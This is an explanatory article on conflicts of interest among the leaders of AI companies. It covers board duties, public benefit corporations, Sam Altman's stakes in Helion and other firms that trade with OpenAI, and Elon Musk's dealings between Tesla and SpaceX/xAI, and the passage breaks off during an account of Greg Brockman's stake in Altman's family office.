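# Shadow boards and financial entanglements: conflicts of interest in the leadership of AI companies

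## What counts as a conflict of interest in running an AI company

A person has a conflict of interest when they make decisions for an organisation and have another interest that could sway those decisions, whether or not it does. A judge who owns shares in the defendant has one, and so does a mayor whose sister is bidding for a road repair contract. In a company, the most important conflicts are those of the directors, who make up its board, and the officers, meaning the chief executive and other senior managers.

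Companies that develop advanced AI are prone to conflicts of interest because they buy enormous amounts of computing power from a small number of firms, some of which own shares in them. By the time Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange in November 2026, it had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Investment in the field is also concentrated. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, traced the interwoven stakes that venture capital funds and big technology companies hold in AI start-ups, and described the result as a bubble around an insular world. The other party to a negotiation may therefore well be an investor, a former colleague, or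 a company in which one of the negotiators owns shares.

### The board and what its members owe

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware. The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* requires a board to manage a company's affairs, or direct the people who do, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. Directors hire and can dismiss the chief executive, set top executives' pay, approve the budget and the biggest contracts, and decide whether to sell the company, but they do not run the business from day to day. Shareholders usually elect the directors, with one vote per share.

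Start-ups differ slightly from this pattern. Venture funds that invest in a young company commonly insist on a board seat to limit their risk, as Fan and Nguyen explain, and a group of such funds often holds most of the votes. The whole board knows that a fund partner who takes a seat answers to both the company and the fund's own backers, who may want a quick sale when the company would do better to wait.

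Directors and officers owe the company two main duties. The duty of care requires a director to read the papers, ask questions, take advice where necessary and think before voting. The duty of loyalty requires directors and officers to put the company's interest before their own. Delaware courts enforce loyalty much more strictly than care. Under the business judgment rule, a court will ordinarily let a decision stand, however badly it turned out, if the directors informed themselves and had nothing personal to gain. If the people who decided stood to profit, they can lose that protection and may have to show that both the price and the process for reaching it were fair to the company.

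### Potential, actual and apparent conflicts

In a hypothetical case, Ruth runs a company that trains AI models and owns a fifth of a firm that makes cooling equipment for data centres.

As long as her company rents all its computing and buys no cooling equipment, Ruth's conflict is *potential*, because she has an outside interest but faces no decision that affects it. The sensible step is to tell the board about the shares now, before she faces such a decision.

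The conflict becomes *actual* when the company decides to build a data centre, the cooling firm bids, and Ruth has to approve the winner. It is actual even if her firm has made the best offer, or if she overcompensates by picking a rival, which may also cost the company money.

Suppose instead that Ruth sold her shares a year before the bidding, but trade directories still list her as an owner. The conflict is now only *apparent*, because she has no interest left to sway her, but an outsider with the public facts would reasonably suspect one. This is not a conflict of interest by the strict definition, but it can still do damage, since staff and investors who distrust the choice of supplier may distrust the next choice too. A published record of the sale would remove the suspicion. Without one, an outsider cannot tell Ruth's case from that of an executive who still owns the shares and is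 hiding them.

Ruth has not yet done anything wrong in any of these versions. People who know an industry tend to own parts of it, and a deal with an insider is sometimes the best one available, as when a founder lends money to a company when no bank will. Delaware courts generally let a conflicted deal stand if disinterested people who knew all the facts were free to accept or refuse it, according to a casebook on H2O, an online library of legal teaching texts. Ruth does harm if she hides her stake or decides based on it. Hiding it is harmful even if the cooling equipment is excellent, because her colleagues lose the chance to check. Anyone who accuses an executive therefore has to prove the stake and the bad decision separately.

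### Related parties, recusal and independence

If Ruth's company signs the contract with her cooling firm, it enters a *related-party transaction*, which is a deal between a company and one of its directors, officers or large shareholders, or their families or firms. The label depends on who the parties are, so it applies even if the price is fair and Ruth took no part in the decision.

*Recusal* means staying out of a decision because of a personal interest in it. In September 2026, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the developer of ChatGPT, while he was also a senior adviser at the US government centre that tests AI models. The foundation announced that in his government job he will recuse himself from everything that concerns OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal extends to other companies' models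 because a verdict on a rival's model could also help or hurt OpenAI.

Recusal leaves the decision to others, and a company wants those people to be both disinterested and independent, two terms that are easily confused. A *disinterested* director has no personal financial stake in the outcome. An *independent* director has no tie to the company or its managers that would impair their judgement, though the test for this varies between laws, courts and stock exchanges. In *Keeping Board Actions Conflict-Free*, a guide by the American law firm Faegre Drinker, independence also means not being financially or personally "beholden" to anyone with an interest in the deal. If Ruth's oldest friend sits on her board and owns nothing in the cooling firm, he is disinterested in the contract, but few people would call him independent of Ruth. A professor who has never met Ruth, but whose pension holds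 a large block of the cooling firm's shares, is independent of her but not disinterested.

Under Delaware's amended statute, courts now presume that an independent director is disinterested. A shareholder who disputes this must present "substantial and particularized facts" showing that the director has a material interest in the deal or a material relationship with someone who does. Being nominated or voted for by a person with a stake in the deal does not, by itself, count against a director, according to the text of section 144 that Counsel Stack reproduces. This rule favors companies in which one person picks most of the board.

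It therefore matters who decides whether a director is independent, and usually the board itself decides. OpenAI promised in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) that most directors of its business arm would be independent, meaning that the board had determined they had no relationship that could compromise their judgement. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, objected that two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that OpenAI profiles on its website as customers. The campaign wrote that this may create conflicts, but did not allege that either man had misused his position.

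The term *shadow board* has two meanings. In management writing, it is a panel of junior staff who advise the executives, which is harmless and sometimes useful. In the study of conflicts of interest, it means people without board seats whose wishes the directors or the chief executive regularly follow. Listening to large investors, lenders and founders is not enough to create a shadow board, since boards do this all the time, and should. UK company law has its own legal test for a related category, the shadow director.

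### Why a public purpose makes self-dealing harder to spot

Under Delaware law, directors of an ordinary company may consider the interests of staff, neighbours or the public only to the extent that this benefits shareholders financially, according to the law firm Cooley's briefing *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm are instead public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies. Section 365 of the Delaware Code requires a PBC's directors to balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company's conduct affects.

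If Ruth's cooling firm charges 15% more than its rival, in an ordinary company she would have to explain how paying more makes money for the shareholders, and an accountant could test her answer. In a PBC, she can add that the more expensive equipment uses less of the neighbouring town's water. That may be true, but nobody can say how many litres of water are worth a dollar of profit, so nobody can show that she weighed the two wrongly. The board itself also decides how to weigh the interests and what to report about them, as Ebrahim (2026) of Tufts University pointed out.

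On 29 July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery widened this latitude. It held that directors of a PBC are not bound by the Revlon duty, which requires the board of an ordinary Delaware company to seek the best price reasonably available once it has decided to sell control. This was the court's first written decision on the question, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Court of Chancery Holds “Revlon Duties” Inapplicable to Directors of PBCs* (2026). Under this ruling, PBC directors may have good reason to accept the lower of two bids, which also gives a director with a private reason to prefer the lower bidder a respectable argument for choosing it.

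*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, recounts how the founders of AI companies chose to give their boards this discretion. They doubted that the profit motive would restrain a dangerous technology and wanted boards to have room to resist it. Directors still owe a full duty of loyalty, and Section 365 protects a balancing decision only if the director who made it was informed and disinterested. Because a court will seldom second-guess the balance itself, a challenge to the decision will depend almost entirely on whether the director had a stake in it.

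Charities pose a similar but more serious difficulty. A charity has no shareholders who can sue the directors or vote them out, its board usually fills its own vacancies, and its beneficiaries may be as broad a group as "humanity". State attorneys general are the main supervisors. At OpenAI, they narrowed the problem by requiring the directors of the business arm to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. The rule does not cover ordinary purchasing or lobbying. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) welcomed the rule but regretted the gap on lobbying.

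### Who chooses the directors

OpenAI has two boards. The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group, the PBC that runs the business, and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Delaware Attorney General (2025) secured this power as a condition of not opposing the restructuring of October 2025. The power comes from a special class of share and does not depend on the size of the Foundation's holding, which was then 26%, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain. Most of the Foundation's directors sit on both boards, so they have largely appointed themselves to the board they oversee. Christiano and Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety committee, attend the Group's board only as non-voting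 observers.

At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders together hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its share sale. Buyers of the public shares therefore cannot outvote the trust or the founders. The trust's share and the founders' special share carry no right to profits, but the founders also own ordinary shares that do. Two founders sit on the board. Dario Amodei is the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei is the president and chairs the board.

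SpaceX became an AI developer in February 2026, when Elon Musk merged his company xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, into it. Musk is SpaceX's chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. According to SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026), he controls a class of shares with ten votes each, whose holders elect a majority of the board, and he decides who fills the other seats as long as he also has most of the combined votes. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, so Delaware's rules do not govern its directors. SpaceX and Anthropic are both *controlled companies*, listed companies in which one holder or group has a majority of the votes for directors. Nasdaq exempts such companies from some governance rules, including the requirement that most directors be independent, and SpaceX told investors that it intended to use such exemptions.

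### Four kinds of tie

Ruth's shares in the cooling firm are an *outside holding*, a stake in another company that may do business with the one she runs. If she and two of her directors had put money into the same fund, they would have *shared finances*, and those directors would risk their own savings by questioning her properly. *Investor dependence* arises when a shareholder also supplies something essential to the company. Microsoft has been both an investor in OpenAI and a supplier to it. Amazon and Google sell Anthropic computing power, and The Tech Portal reported that each held Anthropic shares worth more than $100 billion at Anthropic's offer price.

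People can have *informal influence* over a company without a stake or a contract, though it often comes with them. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Investors pressed for his return, Microsoft offered the staff jobs, and nearly 670 of about 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. According to Fan and Nguyen, Altman was chief executive again five days after his dismissal, under a largely new board. The investors who helped bring this about had no vote on the board, and neither did nearly all of the employees.

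## A chief executive's outside investments and companies

Because Ruth owns a fifth of the cooling firm, she can profit when her AI company buys from it, even if the company overpays. Suppose a rival bids $100 million to cool the new data centre and the cooling firm bids $115 million. If Ruth picks the cooling firm, the AI company pays $15 million more than it needed to. The contract might add $40 million to the cooling firm's value, partly from the profit on the job and partly because a famous customer helps it win more work. Ruth's share of that gain is $8 million. If she also owns 5% of the AI company, her share of the overpayment is $750,000, which leaves her $7.25 million ahead.

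The same steps work for any leader. Call the leader's share of the outside firm *s*, and the rise in that firm's value because of the deal *dV*. Call their share of the company they run *e*, and that company's loss on the deal *L*. The leader's private result is then

*s* × *dV* − *e* × *L*

and whenever this comes out above zero, a deal that hurts the company still pays the person who arranged it. Ruth would have to own more than 53% of the AI company (8 ÷ 15) before choosing the worse bid cost her money. For a leader who owns none of the company, *e* is zero, and any deal that lifts the outside firm's value pays, however much the company loses.

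When a company invests in a firm that its chief executive already partly owns, the executive's stake can rise in value by many times the sum the company spends. This happens most easily with start-ups, because investors value a private firm by multiplying the price of its newest shares by the total number of shares. A fund that pays $10 million for 1% of a start-up therefore values the whole firm at $1 billion, and every earlier shareholder can mark up their own holding to match, although only $10 million has changed hands. A chief executive can raise the paper value of their stake in the same way, by persuading their company to pay a high price for a few new shares.

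A positive result measures the size of the temptation, but it is not evidence that anyone gave in to it. If the deal is good, *L* is zero or negative.

### Helion

Helion Energy is trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion. Sam Altman invested in it and became its chairman around 2015, and in 2021 he put in $375 million of a $500 million funding round, according to GeekWire. In May 2026, testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business, he confirmed under cross-examination that he owned roughly a third of Helion. OpenAI paid him $66,000 in 2024, and he held no direct equity in it, so in the formula his *s* was about a third and his *e* was zero.

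Much of what outsiders know about Altman's dealings on Helion's behalf comes from an April 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation by Berber Jin and Kate Clark, which Mint reprinted. The reporters relied heavily on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Altman's testimony a month later confirmed some of the background but did not settle everything they described.

OpenAI's relationship with Helion began with Altman, who testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). The companies reached a first agreement in 2024. Altman described it in court as giving OpenAI the opportunity to buy power later, and said that OpenAI had never bought or received any.

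In January 2025 Helion announced a round that valued it at $5.4 billion. Altman took part, and according to the Journal he also asked SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, to join. SoftBank was then negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. Its chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the Helion deal personally, which surprised staff who would normally have discussed it. OpenAI paid nothing towards the Helion investment and signed nothing, so its board had no transaction to approve. Any harm to OpenAI would come in the much larger negotiation, if SoftBank expected a favour in return for investing in Helion. The idea that SoftBank wanted anything in return is conjecture, and Son may simply have been interested in fusion. But Altman was asking SoftBank to put money into his own company while he was negotiating with it on OpenAI's behalf.

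Helion missed its 2024 target for its seventh machine, Polaris, to produce more electricity than it consumed. By early 2026 the company was running short of cash and hoped to raise about $1 billion. Altman proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million of this, at a valuation of about $35 billion.

A document in Musk's case put Altman's stake in Helion at about $1.7 billion at the end of 2025. That is 31.5% of Helion's $5.4 billion valuation, which fits his figure of "roughly one-third". At a $35 billion valuation, a 31.5% stake would be worth $11 billion, though issuing new shares would reduce his percentage slightly. If new investors had paid in $1 billion and the $35 billion included their money, Altman's share would have fallen to 30.6%, worth $10.7 billion. The proposal would have raised the paper value of his stake by about $9 billion, or $18 for each dollar OpenAI put in. OpenAI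 would have received about 1.4% of Helion for its $500 million, and if Helion had then failed, Altman would have borne none of OpenAI's loss.

| | Helion's valuation | Altman's stake before dilution | After dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $5.4 billion | $1.7 billion | – |
| His proposal to OpenAI, with $1 billion of new money | $35 billion | $11.0 billion | $10.7 billion |
| Smaller round that Helion planned in April 2026, with $250 million | $15 billion | $4.7 billion | $4.6 billion |
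| Round that Helion announced in June 2026, with $465 million | $15.5 billion | $4.9 billion | $4.7 billion |

These figures are based on the assumptions that Altman bought no shares in the new rounds, that Helion issued none to anyone else, such as employees, and that all its shares are worth the same. The last assumption tends to overstate what older shares would fetch, because late investors in start-ups usually get preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before others receive anything. The $9 billion is best read as an upper limit, both for this reason and because Altman could not have sold a third of a private company with no revenue at the headline price.

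OpenAI refused to invest. Staff who reviewed the request doubted that Helion's technology was viable, and some avoided the Slack channel for discussing it because they feared their messages might end up in court, according to the Journal. The refusal is the best evidence that OpenAI's controls worked, since people below Altman turned down a deal that he wanted and stood to profit from. But the staff's avoidance of the channel suggests a problem that the formula leaves out. When employees think the boss has a personal stake in a decision, those who know most about the subject may stop writing down what they think, leaving the company with less information.

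OpenAI did sign a different contract, which gave it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035, about as much power as 25 Hoover Dams generate. Helion's deal with the steelmaker Nucor is for a single half-gigawatt plant. Altman testified that he knew of a March 2026 agreement, presumably this one, but not its details. He said he had recused himself from the decision to proceed and from approving the final terms.

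A right to buy costs the buyer little if fusion never works, so OpenAI probably lost nothing by signing. But Helion could use the contract at once, and cited it to investors during a funding round that would also raise the value of Altman's stake. Without OpenAI's $500 million, Helion first lowered its target to $250 million at a valuation of $15 billion, with Thrive Capital, a large investor in OpenAI, as the lead. *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Thrive and others invested $465 million in June at a valuation of $15.5 billion, including the new money. Another $35 million in September brought the round to $500 million, according to *Helion funding round grows to $500M* (Stiffler, 2026).

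At that price Altman's stake would be worth about $4.7 billion, a rise of $3 billion. The formula may slightly overestimate the value here, since Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a Chinese article openly hostile to Altman, put it at $4.1 billion or more. If Helion had also issued shares to staff or others, one would expect a gap of about this size.

The share of the $3 billion that came from OpenAI's contract is much harder to estimate. Helion also had a deal to supply Microsoft from 2028 and its agreement with Nucor, and Polaris had heated fusion fuel above 150 million degrees Celsius in a test. Investors were also eager for anything that might power data centres. The OpenAI contract was worth some $300 million to Altman if it accounted for a tenth of the $10 billion rise in Helion's value, and nothing if investors ignored it. Helion brought the contract up with investors,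 which suggests that it expected the contract to matter.

The two prices also give a rough idea of the loss OpenAI avoided. If it had invested at a valuation of $35 billion, its $500 million of shares would have been worth about $220 million at June's price. This comparison slightly favours the critics, because OpenAI's refusal may have pushed the price down. An investment by the most famous company in AI would have encouraged others to pay more, regardless of the state of the physics.

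Altman left Helion's board in March 2026. He wrote that it was difficult to be on both boards as the two companies began to explore working together at significant scale. Leaving ended his duty of loyalty to Helion as a director, which had clashed with his duty to OpenAI whenever the two negotiated. It did not change his shareholding, and the formula does not take board seats into account. In court he agreed that he spent a "huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power. For years he did this while chairing a company that hoped to sell energy.

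In October 2026 the US Commerce Department announced plans to give Helion up to $175 million for research on power semiconductors in return for a non-voting minority stake, according to CNA's *US to award $389 million in R&D funds for power semiconductors*. *USA går in med miljarder i Sam Altmans kärnfusionsbolag* (Stenlund, 2026) describes this as the department's largest commitment yet to a single company in the sector. Altman still owns part of Helion, so both he and the government would benefit if the research succeeds.

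### The rest of the portfolio

Altman built up his investments before and during his time at OpenAI. He ran Y Combinator, a programme that funds and trains start-ups, from 2014 to 2019. His own venture firm, Hydrazine, is now the family office through which he and his husband invest. He and his funds hold stakes in about 400 companies, according to a Wall Street Journal figure cited in VnEconomy's *Sam Altman sở hữu 3,3 tỷ USD thế nào*. He has so many holdings that an AI company buying software, chips, power and data from start-ups will deal with some of them by chance.

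The best evidence of how many of Altman's companies had done business with OpenAI came out in court. On 12 May 2026 Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, exhibited a document that listed Altman's holdings in nine such companies and their value on 31 December 2025. Reuters gave the total as more than $2 billion. Besides Helion, the large holdings were $633 million in Stripe, which makes payment software, and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which develops drugs against ageing. The stake in Cerebras, a chip maker with a $10 billion computing deal with OpenAI, was worth only $3.2 million. The list also included the device maker Humane, the AI software maker Software Applications, the drug developer Trialspark (now Formation Bio) and Degree, which sells staff-management software under the name Lattice. The ninth company was Reddit. Altman had helped to negotiate its content deal with OpenAI, and had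 sold his shares by the end of 2025.

Musk was suing for $150 billion and Altman's removal, so his lawyer had reason to make the list of Altman's holdings and their values look bad. But in his reported testimony, Altman did not dispute owning the holdings. He rejected the accusation of self-dealing and said he had recused himself from key discussions with companies in which he had invested.

The nine differ greatly in how much of a conflict they create. Stripe handles payments for a vast number of businesses, and OpenAI's business can hardly change its value much, so Altman's $633 million there creates less of a temptation than its size suggests. Helion had no revenue, and a single customer could change what investors thought of it. The conflict therefore depends less on the size of the holding than on how much one deal could change the other company's value. Early-stage start-ups, which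 have few customers and no market price, are the most easily affected.

Stoke Space, a rocket maker in Kent, Washington, is a smaller example that was missing from the list. According to the Journal, Altman asked the company in the summer of 2025 whether it would join OpenAI in building data centres in space, and proposed that OpenAI buy it or take a controlling stake. His husband had invested in Stoke through Hydrazine. The stake belongs to his husband as well as to Altman, but the conflict is the same because the money stays in their household and the usual definition of a related party includes family. A takeover would have converted the stake into cash or OpenAI shares, whereas a funding round would only have raised its value on paper.

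People close to OpenAI said these talks were no longer active after the Journal asked about them in December 2025. Talks about buying rocket launches continued into 2026, even though Altman had called the idea of data centres in space "ridiculous" at an event in India that February. The two companies have not announced a deal, so *dV* is still zero and this counts as a potential conflict.

Merge Labs is a brain-computer interface company that Altman helped to start in 2025 and that competes with Musk's Neuralink. OpenAI said in January 2026 that it was investing in Merge. Altman sits on Merge's board, but his spokesperson told the Journal that he owns no equity in it. If so, *s* is zero and the formula gives no private gain. He still owes a director's loyalty to both companies, and he may want a company he co-founded to succeed for non-financial reasons. The Journal's reporters offered another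 reason, which is that both Merge and Stoke would challenge companies that belong to Musk, a personal rival who was suing him. The wish to beat a rival is also an interest that can sway a decision, but it would not appear in a register of shareholdings.

Legal ownership can also overstate a person's financial interest. The OpenAI Startup Fund raised $175 million to buy stakes in young AI companies, and regulatory filings listed Altman as an owner. A spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that he would receive no financial benefit from it. By that account, his *s*, the share of any profit that would reach him, was zero. Applying the formula therefore requires finding out who gets the money, which the name on a filing does not always show.

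According to the Journal, Altman has pledged his start-up shares as collateral for a line of credit with JPMorgan, and he uses the credit to invest in other companies. Such borrowing can turn paper gains into cash. If a bank lends 20 cents for every dollar of pledged shares, a funding round that raises their value by $1 billion lets the borrower draw another $200 million without selling anything or waiting for the start-up to earn a profit.

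When shares used as collateral lose value, the lender can usually demand repayment or more shares. A leader who has borrowed against a start-up's shares therefore has a strong motive to stop it from raising money at a lower price, which start-ups are most likely to have to do when they are short of cash. The public terms of Altman's credit line do not show whether Helion shares are part of the collateral. If they are, Helion's shortage of money in early 2026 threatened his other investments too.

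Secrecy about these holdings made the conflicts harder to manage. Some of the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023 felt that without disclosure of his investments they could not tell how he might benefit from OpenAI's deals. The board that took over set up an audit committee to review such conflicts and strengthened its policy, but never published the details. More should become public if OpenAI lists its shares. Chang (2026) reported in June, in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, that the company had filed confidentially for a listing, which it later postponed. Its president, Greg Brockman, has said he thinks it will be ready in 2027, according to Sostav's *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году*. For now, outsiders know about the holdings mostly from a competitor's lawsuit and from the Journal, whose findings the House Oversight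 Committee (2026) quoted when it asked Altman for documents.

### When the executive runs both companies

Altman owned part of Helion and sat on its board, but other people managed it. Elon Musk runs both the buyer and the seller when the car maker Tesla sells to SpaceX or xAI, because he is chief executive of Tesla and of SpaceX, which is now xAI's parent.

SpaceX, which merged with xAI, had to publish figures on the two companies' dealings with Tesla before it could sell shares to the public. In 2025 xAI bought $506 million of goods and services from Tesla, mostly Megapacks, the container-sized batteries that steady the power supply of its data centres. It bought another $34 million in the first two months of 2026, according to Electrek's *SpaceX S-1 reveals Tesla’s Terafab deal is far from done*. SpaceX spent $144 million with Tesla in 2025, up from $4 million the year before. Tesla invested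 $2 billion in xAI, and the merger turned that stake into just under 19 million SpaceX shares, less than 1% of the company. Tesla also spent $4 million on advertising on X, Musk's social network, after Musk had insisted for years that Tesla does not advertise.

The Irish Times reported that $131 million of SpaceX's $144 million went on Cybertrucks, Tesla's stainless-steel pickups, at the suggested retail price, enough to buy more than 1,000 trucks. Paying the list price gave SpaceX some protection against overpaying, because Tesla would ask the same of any customer, although a buyer of 1,000 vehicles might expect a discount. But investors cannot tell from the price whether a rocket company needed so many Cybertrucks. If it did not, the purchase was a gift to Tesla even at a fair price, just as overpaying for trucks it needed would have been.

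Tesla's $506 million in battery sales to xAI are easier to defend. An AI data centre needs large amounts of battery storage, Tesla is a major manufacturer of it, and xAI was building in a hurry. An independent buyer could have made the same choice, but confirming that would require rival quotes, delivery dates and the names of the people who compared them.

Musk's own gain from a deal between his companies depends on how much of each he owns. If SpaceX overpays Tesla by $100, he gains through his Tesla shares and loses through his SpaceX shares, so he comes out ahead only if he owns a larger percentage of Tesla. If he owned 40% of SpaceX and 15% of Tesla, the overpayment would cost him $25 overall. An underpayment of $100 would earn him $25 at the expense of Tesla's other shareholders. A Musk deal therefore does not necessarily favour the seller. The outside shareholders of whichever company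 he owns less of need to watch the terms, and which company that is can change when he buys, sells or receives shares as pay.

Joint projects are harder to police than purchases because they have no agreed price at the start. In March 2026, Musk announced Terafab, a $25 billion chip factory meant to make one kind of chip for Tesla's cars and robots and another for SpaceX's computing equipment in orbit. The two companies are also developing Macrohard, a system of AI agents for office and software work. According to Electrek, SpaceX told investors that it had agreed only a "general framework" with Tesla on Terafab, and that the companies had not settled the financial terms or the ownership of intellectual property for either project. If Macrohard became very valuable, Musk would be deciding how to divide it between two companies in which he owns stakes of different sizes.

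The duty of loyalty ordinarily requires a director who comes across an opportunity in the company's line of business to offer it to the company before taking it elsewhere. SpaceX's charter gives up the company's claim to certain such opportunities that come to Musk. The prospectus, as quoted by Electrek, adds that he and his affiliates are free to own or run businesses that compete with SpaceX, and that he "does not devote his full time and attention" to the company. On these terms, a shareholder would struggle to object if he started another AI company.

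These warnings let buyers of the shares pay less to account for the risk, which OpenAI's backers could not do for holdings nobody had told them about. But the warnings give buyers no way to reduce the risk, since Musk can outvote them, according to SpaceX's Form S-1.

SpaceX has further deals with Musk's private businesses. xAI pays rent to Musk Industries. The Boring Company, his tunnelling firm, does construction work for SpaceX in Texas, and another of his companies provides security. If he owns the private business outright, *s* is 100%, so he receives every dollar of overcharging but bears only his own share of SpaceX's loss. The sums are probably far smaller than Tesla's, but the incentive per dollar is the strongest in the group.

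### Would shares in the company cure the problem?

One common proposal is to give a chief executive like Altman a large block of shares in the company he runs, which would raise *e* in the formula. Public companies commonly pay their leaders this way so that the leader loses money when the company does.

The Helion proposal is a hard test for this idea. Suppose Altman had owned 5% of OpenAI. If OpenAI had lost its whole $500 million, his share of the loss would have been $25 million, against a paper gain of $9 billion. Even if he had owned all of OpenAI, he would have lost only $500 million, so no shareholding would have made the deal unprofitable for him on paper. He might have discounted the paper gain heavily, and he should have, but a $25 million loss would have outweighed it only if he expected to receive less than a third of a cent from each dollar.

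Owning equity in the company would give a chief executive good reason to bargain hard when his outside holdings are small. Altman's Cerebras stake was worth $3.2 million at the end of 2025. If it had tripled because of OpenAI's $10 billion deal with Cerebras, he would have gained $6.4 million. With a 5% stake in OpenAI, he would have lost the same amount if OpenAI had overpaid by $128 million, a little over 1% of the contract.

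A 5% stake in OpenAI would also affect how Altman spends his time. At the valuation of about $850 billion that the Journal expected, it would be worth $42.5 billion, several times his Helion stake. Altman has said that Helion is the only pursuit besides OpenAI that takes up much of his time, and a leader with nine-tenths of his wealth in OpenAI would have less reason to divide his attention. He would also lose more if a scandal over self-dealing hurt OpenAI's value, though that value would have to fall by about a fifth for his stake to lose $9 billion.

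Musk's case weakens the argument further. He has large shareholdings in both Tesla and SpaceX, and trade between them still grew. Owning more of the buyer changes which side he has reason to favour. He would be financially neutral only if he held the same fraction of every company in the deal, which in practice means merging them, as he did with xAI and SpaceX. The merger ended the conflict over deals between those two, but shifted the dispute to one large decision, the terms on which SpaceX took over xAI.

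At an AI company with a public purpose, owning shares also creates a conflict of interest. OpenAI's chief executive has no equity because the company began as a nonprofit, and Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he did the job because he loved it. A leader with $42.5 billion in shares would lose a lot of money by delaying a product over a safety concern, and the founders of these companies worried about that pressure. Anthropic's founders own shares in their company, so they face it too. OpenAI has to choose between a chief executive whose fortune depends on companies that trade with it and one whose fortune depends on how fast it grows.

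Boards of public companies give executives equity and also typically bar them from holding significant stakes in outside ventures, according to the Journal. The bar is the main protection against self-dealing, because an executive who owns no part of a supplier gains nothing from favouring it. Executives can readily sell outside shares that trade on a stock exchange, as Altman's Reddit shares did. Selling a third of a private fusion company is much harder, because a quick sale might fetch a poor price and damage the company by suggesting that its main backer had lost faith. A board can avoid most of these problems by asking about outside holdings before it hires someone, when they may still be small.

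### The case for well-connected leaders

Defenders of outside holdings have a serious argument against a strict bar. People who invest early in new industries know which firms are good. Altman was interested in fusion a decade before AI companies began to worry about electricity, and Helion's spokesperson called him a longtime champion of the company. If fusion works, a right to buy 50 gigawatts would be valuable to OpenAI, and a chief executive with no interest in energy might never have looked for it. Musk can likewise get batteries, rockets and computing power to work together in ways that separate companies would take years to negotiate.

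Most of this benefit comes from knowledge and contacts, which a leader can have without owning shares. Nucor also signed with Helion, so Helion could find customers whose leaders didn't own part of it. Microsoft signed too, but it is a less independent example because it is a large investor in OpenAI. Altman's $375 million investment shows that he believed in Helion in 2021, which a buyer might find reassuring. But it also meant that in 2026, when OpenAI's own staff had doubts about Helion's machine and the company needed an honest opinion on whether it would work, the executive who knew most about it also had the most to lose if it wouldn't.

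OpenAI's deal with Cerebras shows another way a company can benefit from a well-connected chief executive. OpenAI committed to order chips from Cerebras and lend it money, and in return obtained the right to a stake of roughly 3%. Weinberg reported in *OpenAI Is Making Billions Just by Promising to Buy From Suppliers* that the stake could eventually be worth more than $5 billion. A large customer raises a young supplier's value by signing with it, and OpenAI took some of that added value in shares. Altman appeared in a video promoting the Cerebras share sale, but his own holding was tiny compared with OpenAI's.

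The reported terms of the Helion agreement gave OpenAI a right to electricity, with no mention of shares. A similar 3% stake in Helion would have been worth about $465 million at June's price. The Cerebras deal also included a loan, so OpenAI might not have got as much from Helion for a promise alone, but a negotiator with no stake in Helion would have had good reason to ask for shares.

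## Financial ties among directors and executives

Ruth still needs her board to approve the cooling contract. Suppose that Daniel, one of her directors, owns nothing in the cooling firm but has money in an investment fund that Ruth manages, and his place in the fund is worth $10 million to him. He notices that the cooling firm's bid is $15 million too high. He owns 0.1% of the AI company, so stopping the deal would save him $15,000. If he thinks there is a 1% chance that Ruth would take offence and drop him from the fund, speaking up would cost him $100,000 on average.

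Silence pays a director whenever

*p* × *W* > *e* × *L*

where *W* is what the tie to the executive is worth to him and *p* is the chance that objecting would cost him the tie. As in the formula for an executive's own gain, *e* is his share of the company and *L* is the company's loss. For Daniel, any chance above about one in 670 is enough. Ruth doesn't have to threaten him or even know that he is worried, and he may sincerely talk himself into thinking the price is reasonable.

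If Daniel owned shares in the cooling firm instead, he could leave the room for one vote and let the other directors decide. But his dependence on Ruth bears on votes about her pay, whether to believe her account of a safety problem, and whether to dismiss her. He can't step out of all of these, because judging Ruth is most of a director's job.

### Brockman's interest in Altman's family office

Under questioning by Musk's lawyer on 4 May 2026, OpenAI co-founder and president Greg Brockman disclosed that Altman had given him a stake in Altman's family office in 2017, then worth $10 million, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026). OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit at that point and had no shares to offer him.

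Altman mentioned the arrangement at the time to Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office. Birchall told Musk by email that Altman had "compensated Greg on the side" and that Brockman could end up with "a greater allegiance to Sam". Musk forwarded the email to Brockman with two question marks.

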